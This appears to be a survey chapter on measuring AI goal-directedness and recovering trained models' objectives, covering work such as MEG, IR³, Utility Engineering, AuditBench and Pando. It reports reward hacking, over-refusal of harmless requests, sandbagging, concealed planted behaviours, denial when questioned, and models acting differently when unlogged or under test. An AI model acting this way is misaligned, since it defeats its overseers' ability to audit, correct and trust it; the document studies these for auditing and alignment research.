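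Dennett's position lies between the as-if and realist views of explanation. He thinks that whether a system has a certain belief is an objective fact, but that people can discover it only by using the intentional stance and seeing how well it works. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could cut open a chair and find its centre of gravity, but a designer who puts it in the wrong place will make a chair that falls over.

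*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best tool available for explaining what language models do. Programmers normally understand software by what they designed it to do, but this helps much less when a program's behaviour comes from training.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Each kind of description starts with a probability of one half. After some actions, Bayes' rule gives

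$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}}},$$

where each $M$ is the average probability that descriptions of that kind gave to the actions. A thermostat comes out close to a tie, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is different. Its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

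Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle's moves could depend only on the square in front of it and its previous move. In the agent descriptions, its goal could be any of the four balloons. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each path, where a lower value means a better explanation.

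| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of 6.9, as in the third row, means an agent is about 900 times as likely as a device. The clumsy 66-step route is also classified as an agent's, because no simple reaction to walls would have led to a balloon so hard to reach. For the path that changes direction, the score of 30.3 comes from a model in which agents can switch goals. Without that option, the agent's score was 92.1, which was worse than the device's.

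The method gave a 92% probability that the random path came from a device. But assigning equal probability to each of the four moves would have scored 138.6, better than either description, so the 92% means only that a device was the more probable of two poor explanations.

The results also depend on which goals the investigator lists. The triangle that turned at walls might have had the goal of avoiding them, but that was not one of the four goals listed. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their probability subjective, because it reflects what the observer knows and assumes.

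### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal-seeking description with pure chance instead of a mechanical rival. Their score is the answer to a question about prediction: how much better can someone predict the agent by assuming that it pursues a goal $U$ than by assuming that it acts at random? When the agent can see the state, the definition comes to

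$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_k \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions, and $\pi_k$ follows the usual exponential rule, in which better actions are more likely and $k$ sets how strongly the agent favours them. *Maximum entropy* means that $\pi_k$ is the most random policy that achieves a given level of success, so the prediction requires no assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and how well it achieves it.

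Suppose a cleaning robot starts in one of ten places along a corridor, all equally likely, and has to turn left or right to reach its charger. It turns towards the charger from eight of the places. The best prediction of this kind is that it turns towards the charger with probability 0.8, wherever it starts. The average log-probability of its actual turns is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the robot's score is the difference, 0.19.

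| Starting places from which it turns towards the charger | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

The score falls quickly with the first few mistakes and doesn't depend on their pattern. A robot that always fails from the same two places scores 0.19, and so does one that fails at random a fifth of the time. But if the investigator allows goals that depend on the starting place, the first robot scores 0.69, because "reach the charger, except from those two places" predicts every turn.

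MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on this choice. In the extreme case, any agent that never varies its behaviour gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Scoring a language model for goals about the text it writes would therefore reveal little.

In the last row, the robot always avoids the charger and scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues reason that neither result is likely to be an accident, and add that anyone who dislikes this scoring can give below-chance performance a negative sign. Without that change, the doctor who wants correct diagnoses and the anti-rational doctor who wants wrong ones count as equally goal-directed.

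A high score also cannot show that a goal is final. If the robot's turns affect whether it reaches the charger only by affecting whether it gets through a doorway, its score for the doorway is at least as high as for the charger. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for the case where they consider every possible goal about the doorway and every possible goal about the charger.

They tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a target without falling off a cliff. A perfect agent scored 37.8 for the stated reward when the target was one square, and 18.9 when it was four squares wide, since succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. When the algorithm could search for the goal instead of using the stated reward, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better.

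An agent that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the stated reward. Under the exponential rule, serious mistakes are rare, so an agent that steps off cliffs at random probably looks nearly indifferent to falling. A person watching it would more likely say it wanted to reach the target and was careless.

### Unable or unwilling?

A robot that turns the wrong way from two places may have a faulty sensor, and a low score would then reflect its abilities more than its goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how much of its ability a model uses:

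$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a language model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To estimate what the model could achieve, the researchers first ask it only to work out the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers, each built from the blocks that look tallest given those errors. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the model's towers 17 cm and the simulated ones 18 cm, the model would score (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 by doing as well as its measurements allow.

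The other tasks involve splitting blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model knows the heights and only has to name the best split. In another, it also has to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines building with measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks and 30 random seeds per task. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have fallen short only on the two tasks that required measuring. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower, so its score was lower.

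The clearest sign of slack was that every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers using only the measurements it had.

Longer conversations can make language models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length alone does not explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its estimated ability.

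These models are all old now, and the method matters more than their ranking. The method's main weakness is that it treats a model's performance on the small task as its full ability. A model that measures a block only three times when measuring is its whole task may not be using its full ability there either, and if it falls equally short in both tasks, it still gets the top score. The larger task also requires the model to organise its work, and poor organisation could look like poor effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right general approach, which makes this less likely. But the models needed a hint that their first idea for splitting the blocks might not be the best.

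### Looking inside the agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and internal representations of one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. It chose good moves less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

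Then they changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them, transposing them or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. A model that merely tended to move right and down would have done much worse on some of the altered grids, so the result is fairly good evidence that the position of the goal guided the model's moves.

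Adding a useless key did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 3% of its moves were wrong, and 75% of those were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys lead to progress.

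They trained small networks, called *probes*, to predict what each square contained from the model's internal activity. The best probes were right about 70% of the time. They marked the goal's square as a goal in 83% to 99% of cases, but often marked neighbouring squares as goals too.

This map can help distinguish false beliefs from lack of effort. If the model represents the goal as one square to the left of its true position, a wrong move may be sensible given that belief. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

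That percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two of the four directions on an open grid often lead towards the goal, so a map with the goal in a random place would also make many wrong moves count as right. In the most maze-like grids, where usually only one direction is right, the figure was 37.4%, not far above the 25% expected by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, with about 87% right on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. If the probes had captured what the model was acting on, its moves should have fitted the decoded map better. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to reducing a blurred map to a single best guess. Allowing several possible positions raised the fit, but it would do so for almost any map, because each extra position makes more moves count as right.

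The model reasons in writing before it moves. After this reasoning, the probes' accuracy was lower for the map (60%, down from 75%) but higher for the next move (66.5%, up from 41.5%). This is consistent with the model using the map to choose a move and then retaining mainly information about the move.

Both the model's behaviour and the probes indicate that it keeps track of the goal and moves towards it. Many of its mistakes look like lapses when judged from behaviour alone, but like reasonable moves on the decoded map. The experiments that could have settled the matter were less successful. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Changing one layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect on the model's moves. Changing every layer at once did affect them, but only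 at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The probes may therefore have read a copy of the information that the model wasn't using.

### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that we cannot measure goal-directedness objectively, either by observing an agent's behaviour or by probing its internal states.

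In a maze with no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If the mouse runs to some cheese, its behaviour doesn't show whether it wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. With two mice, each one's behaviour may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

Looking inside the mouse brings other problems. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. The goal may also depend on facts outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may in effect be looking for cheese, though nothing inside it represents cheese.

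Rajcic and Søgaard support the first of these two points with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. But running each network on examples of both tasks would reveal which one it had learned, so the weights must contain that information. The experiment therefore shows only that these probes could not detect it. Arghal and colleagues used probes that read a model's activity during a task instead of its raw weights, and these did locate the goal.

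An experimenter can address the cheese examples by changing the maze, such as by adding cheese, swapping it for another food or feeding the mouse first. This won't settle every fine distinction, and some descriptions will predict the same behaviour in every maze. But a developer who wants to know whether an agent will try to block access to its own server doesn't need to choose between every possible wording of that goal. The second mouse is harder to deal with, because an experimenter can treat it as part of the surroundings only while its habits stay fixed, and the score may not hold with a partner that adapts.

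Dennett would accept that we can see a goal only if we describe things in a certain way. He would deny that this makes the goal a matter of taste, because predictions based on it can fail. Two investigators who choose different variables may give the robot different scores, but where the robot goes next does not depend on their choice.

Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations for features such as persistence, without first assuming that the agents have goals. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour, but an observer who reports that an agent persisted has to say what it persisted in, and so still has to choose a description. They are also open to using the existing measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. The disagreement is therefore smaller than their title suggests, because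 Orseau and colleagues already call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may only mean that someone measured the wrong variables.

### Goals from the prompt and goals from training

Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They point out that developers may also have trained it to give short answers and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block 20 times. A model that stops early may therefore be unmotivated, or it may be strongly motivated to be brief. The useless key may also reflect a goal from outside the instructions, since the instructions gave no reason to get it.

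An investigator can separate the two by varying the instructions and seeing what stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues note that to fully appreciate how goal-directed an agent that takes instructions is, the investigator must include the instruction among the variables. Suppose a developer tells three robots to go left in half of the trials and right in the other half.

| Robot | Score for following the instruction | Score for going left |
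|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes left when told to, but goes right only 60% of the time when told to | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The first robot has no preference of its own between left and right, and the second ignores its instructions. The third mostly obeys but is biased towards going left, which could come from its training or from a bad wheel. If the developer only tells them to go left, all three will go left every time, and we can't distinguish them by either score.

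## Can the objectives of a trained AI model be recovered from its behaviour?

If goals can be inferred from behaviour at all, it should be possible with AI models, because developers can study them more closely than anyone can study a person. To find out whether a robot follows instructions or just prefers going left, its developer can tell it to go right a thousand times and reset its memory after each trial. A hospital can't test a doctor this way or read her thoughts, whereas a developer can also record a model's internal activity and change it. Developers often know the reward they used in training, so they can compare it with the reward that an algorithm infers.

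Language models have the further advantage that investigators know exactly how actions change the state, although the model's planner remains unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing text as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a *token*, a word or part of one. Skalse and Abate found that being slightly wrong about how actions change the state can ruin an inferred reward.

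Most chatbots learn partly from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their judgments, then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Sun and van der Schaar treat this as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. This use is prescriptive because the developers infer a reward from people to train a program. Investigators who want to explain the finished chatbot can apply the same kind of inference to its answers.

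The training reward doesn't determine what the trained model pursues. A chatbot rewarded for harmless answers might learn to avoid insulting people, to avoid a list of rude words, or to change the subject whenever a conversation gets heated. All three could earn nearly the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Utility Engineering* against confusing a reward model with the language model's own values. Checking whether a method recovers the training reward is a useful test, but a method that always returned that reward would be wrong about any model that had learned something else.

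### Recovering a known reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) built a reward model that scores text for toxicity and used it to make two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. They then tried to recover the reward from the models' text. Their algorithm, which is similar to Abbeel and Ng's, searches for a reward that scores non-toxic text from the tuned model above toxic text from the original model. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards were right 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

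These scores were slightly better than the original reward model's, which is odd for a recovered reward model, since an exact copy would repeat the original's mistakes. The algorithm also received non-toxic text as its good examples and toxic text as its bad ones, so it could have learned to detect toxicity without learning anything about the tuned model. An auditor who didn't already know what the training had rewarded couldn't sort the examples this way.

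The researchers also trained fresh models on the recovered rewards. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of writing something toxic was 12.4% before any tuning, 6.7% after tuning on the original reward and 6.2% after tuning on the recovered one. The larger model's figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. Tuning on the original reward had hardly changed the larger model's toxicity, so the close match there is little evidence that the two rewards have similar effects.

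The recovered reward was also ambiguous. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data and compared eight that performed about equally well. Some gave toxic text large penalties, and others gave non-toxic text large bonuses. Some of this difference may be harmless, because adding the same number to every answer's score doesn't change which answer is best. Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety as a strength that reflects the range of human preferences. But all eight rewards came from the same algorithm and the same data, so their differences can't show how people differ.

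*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) handles ambiguity more directly by calculating a probability distribution over rewards. A wide distribution shows that many rewards fit the behaviour, but a narrow one can be misleading because it depends on an assumed planner that may be wrong.

Joselowitz and colleagues tested the recovered reward on new material by editing sentences. Adding toxic words to a harmless sentence lowered its reward, and removing them from a toxic one raised it. This shows that the reward responds to toxicity in unfamiliar sentences, but not that anyone could use it to predict what the tuned model would write in response to an unfamiliar kind of request.

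### Searching a reward for signs of cheating

A model engages in *reward hacking* when it scores well without doing what its developers intended, for example by padding its answers because the reward model favours long ones. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, look for this by comparing a model before and after tuning. They assume that tuning maximised a reward, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. For an answer $\tau$ to a prompt $x$, the reward must then be

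$$R(x,\tau) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(\tau\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to that prompt. Suppose tuning raises the probability of a long answer from 5% to 20% and lowers that of a short answer from 20% to 5%. The long answer's reward is then higher by $\beta(\ln 4 + \ln 4)$, or about $2.8\beta$.

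As with Rawat and Rust's logarithm of choice probabilities, calculating such a reward doesn't show that the model has an objective. The formula also reflects only what tuning changed. If the model already tended to give long answers before tuning, that tendency won't appear in the reward.

Beigi and colleagues train a separate network to pick out the tuned model's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the original model. They use the network's score as the reconstructed reward. They tried this with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and the real reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of comparisons between answers.

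New models were then trained on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' answers to those of the originally tuned models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Training directly on the two models' answers, without a separate reward, worked slightly better, but people can inspect the reconstructed reward.

To make inspection possible, the researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The reward then becomes a sum of contributions from these features, and the researchers flag any that contribute unusually much to known examples of hacking. For a model that wrote too much, they found 22 such features, which corresponded to habits like restating the answer and adding needless caveats. The flagged features detected hacked answers with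 a score of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the kind of hacking, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Simple rules of thumb, such as checking the length, scored 0.58 to 0.79.

The strongest evidence comes from an intervention by Beigi and colleagues on a model that refused 23.4% of harmless requests, apparently because its training had rewarded caution too much. When they trained it further with a penalty on the flagged features, the rate fell to 8.2%, and the model still refused harmful requests at least as often as before. The reconstruction therefore helped to predict how a new kind of training would change the model.

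However, the features belong to the network that the researchers trained, not to the language model they were studying, so the evidence is still behavioural. The method also needs about 100 to 500 examples of hacking, which its developers acknowledge limits its use against unanticipated hacking. A model that hacked only when no auditor was sampling its answers would provide no examples, and its reconstructed reward would show no sign of hacking.

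### Weights on competing values

Another way to get a readable reward, besides writing it as code, is to start from a theory with a few named quantities. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrow a model that psychologists built to explain polite speech. Suppose a friend asks about a cake that deserves one star out of five. The speaker chooses among eight descriptions, and the model gives each description $u$ the value

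$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u).$$

$U_{\text{inf}}$ measures how well the description conveys the truth, and $U_{\text{soc}}$ measures how good it makes the friend feel. $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well it makes the speaker appear to have a chosen balance of honesty and kindness. A further number, $\phi$, sets that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. Better descriptions are more likely, by the usual exponential rule. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to say something like "not amazing".

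Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to answers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chatbots. Instructions to be honest or kind moved $\phi$ in the expected direction, and further than similar instructions move it in people. Models that reasoned before answering had a $\phi$ about 0.2 higher than models that didn't. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because the comparison often involved different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini. Raising the amount of reasoning from low to medium made no significant difference.

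The researchers also followed two open models through eight combinations of base model, feedback data and training method. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on information than feedback that emphasised harmlessness. But models trained on the same feedback still ended up with different weights, and the researchers suspect that the base model and its original training data matter more than the feedback. If so, an auditor who knew the feedback reward exactly would still be missing a large part of what shaped the model.

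The fitted weights predicted held-out answers with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights chosen at random. Random weights are a weak baseline, and the held-out answers came from the same kinds of scenario as the answers used for fitting. A harder test would be to fit the weights to answers about cakes and then predict how candid the model is about a user's business plan. Murthy and colleagues admit that such cognitive models are hard to extend to open-ended conversation, and that the values that explain people may not be the best ones for explaining language models. A model can also easily recognise a multiple-choice question about an imaginary cake as a test, so the weights may not describe how it talks to a real baker.

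### Do forced choices reveal preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues used a much broader set of questions. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which of two they preferred and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome. If outcome $x$ has average utility $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, the model should prefer it to $y$ with probability

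$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, an average advantage of 1, with both variances at 0.5, gives a probability of 84%.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random answers would form cycles 25% of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Some of these values were alarming. For example, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

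The lack of cycles is good evidence that the answers follow some stable ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking expresses a goal. A program that always chose the longer description would produce no cycles either. The rate of ten to one also depends on a fitted curve, $U(N) = a\ln N + b$, for the value of saving $N$ lives in a country. If two countries have the same $a$, and $b$ differs by 0.7, the exchange rate is $e^{0.7/a}$. That is about 2 when $a$ is 1 and about 10 when $a$ is 0.3. A model whose choices depend little on whether 10 people or 100 are saved can therefore seem to value nationalities very differently, even if it favours one only slightly.

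In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, with and without a neutral option. On a four-point scale without one, it favoured lives in some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included one, it chose "no preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues argue that such answers result largely from how the question is asked. In a separate survey of five models, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words often changed the answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

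The neutral answers show that the ranking doesn't control GPT-4o's replies when it can decline to rank, but they don't rule out a tendency to favour some options. GPT-4o may have learned that "no preference" is the correct reply to this question, and forcing a truly indifferent model to choose should have produced no consistent favourites. Khan and colleagues studied only one model in this experiment and averaged its ratings instead of fitting utilities. They say that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

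Which format matters more depends on what the model will be used for. A program that decides which of two patients gets the last dose of a drug can't answer "no preference". To learn how it would decide, an investigator could give it realistic patient files that mention nationality among many other details, and vary the nationality. Such files would also look less like a test of its values. Mazeika and colleagues used a format somewhat closer to this by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities predict choices in another format, though the situations were still imaginary.

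### Planting an objective and looking for it

To check an inferred objective, researchers need a model whose real objective they know, and knowing the training reward doesn't guarantee that they do. Some researchers therefore deliberately train a fault into a model and ask others to find it. In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model with a concealed tendency to exploit its reward, and three found it. But investigators can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to show which kinds of evidence helped.

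In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

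With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful added tool, which raised the success rate to 58.0%, removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text from a wide variety of openings written by a second AI. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on those with the stronger training against confessing.

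These figures depend on the investigator's skill as well as the tools. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have used it.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) set a more exact test, in which the investigator has to predict new decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. The rule used one to four of the facts. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to explain them falsely, and the rest did not learn to explain them. An AI investigator saw ten decisions, sometimes with extra evidence,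 and predicted the others. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Evidence, in addition to the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (internal) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens (internal) | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| None, but assuming the rule is a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

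*Relevance patching* uses the model's internal activity to estimate how much each fact affects its answer. The *logit lens* converts the model's intermediate activity into predicted words. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens mostly reflected which facts the model represented, whether or not the rule used them. An auditor could therefore learn correctly from such a tool that a model tracks a car's colour, but wrongly conclude that the colour is why the model buys the car.

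The last row shows the results for a simple program that considered only decision trees and took a vote among those that fitted the ten decisions. When the explanations were false, it did almost as well as relevance patching. It used no internal evidence, but it started with the right assumption about the form of the rule, an advantage that investigators of real models don't have.

Results from planted objectives also depend on how researchers plant them. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that learning the hidden rule had damaged the models'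 ability to hold a conversation. When they retrained the models by a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on those that recovered most of their general ability.

The poor results for the logit lens in *Pando* may therefore partly reflect damaged models. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in medical models they had trained to be biased, for instance to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient was a woman. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the damage hid the rules. But they do give auditors a reason to distrust a comparison of tools if all the faults were planted in the same way.

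### When a model behaves differently under test

Unlimited sampling doesn't help recover a model's objectives if the model can distinguish a test from real use. Suppose it follows one policy when it detects an audit and another when it doesn't. Any method that learns from its answers during the audit will describe the audit policy, and more samples will only make that description more precise.

Auditors can sometimes find the condition that triggers a behaviour by varying it. One of the *Pando* scenarios asks a model whether to violate a safety policy, and the facts it receives include whether anyone is logging its actions. If the hidden rule is to violate the policy only when logging is off, an auditor can switch that fact and see the answer change. This works because the model has no information except what the auditor provides. Finding the condition is much harder if the model relies on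 clues that the auditor hasn't noticed, such as the artificial style of test questions.

In a milder example from *AuditBench*, the hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found it through ordinary conversation, and none of the internal tools helped. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with weaker training against confessing.

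Those models had learned to deny their behaviour, but they still displayed it when the right person asked. A model that suppressed the behaviour throughout an audit would be a harder case. The closest evidence Sheshadri and colleagues cite is a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors with access only to models' answers couldn't identify the ones that deliberately performed below their ability.
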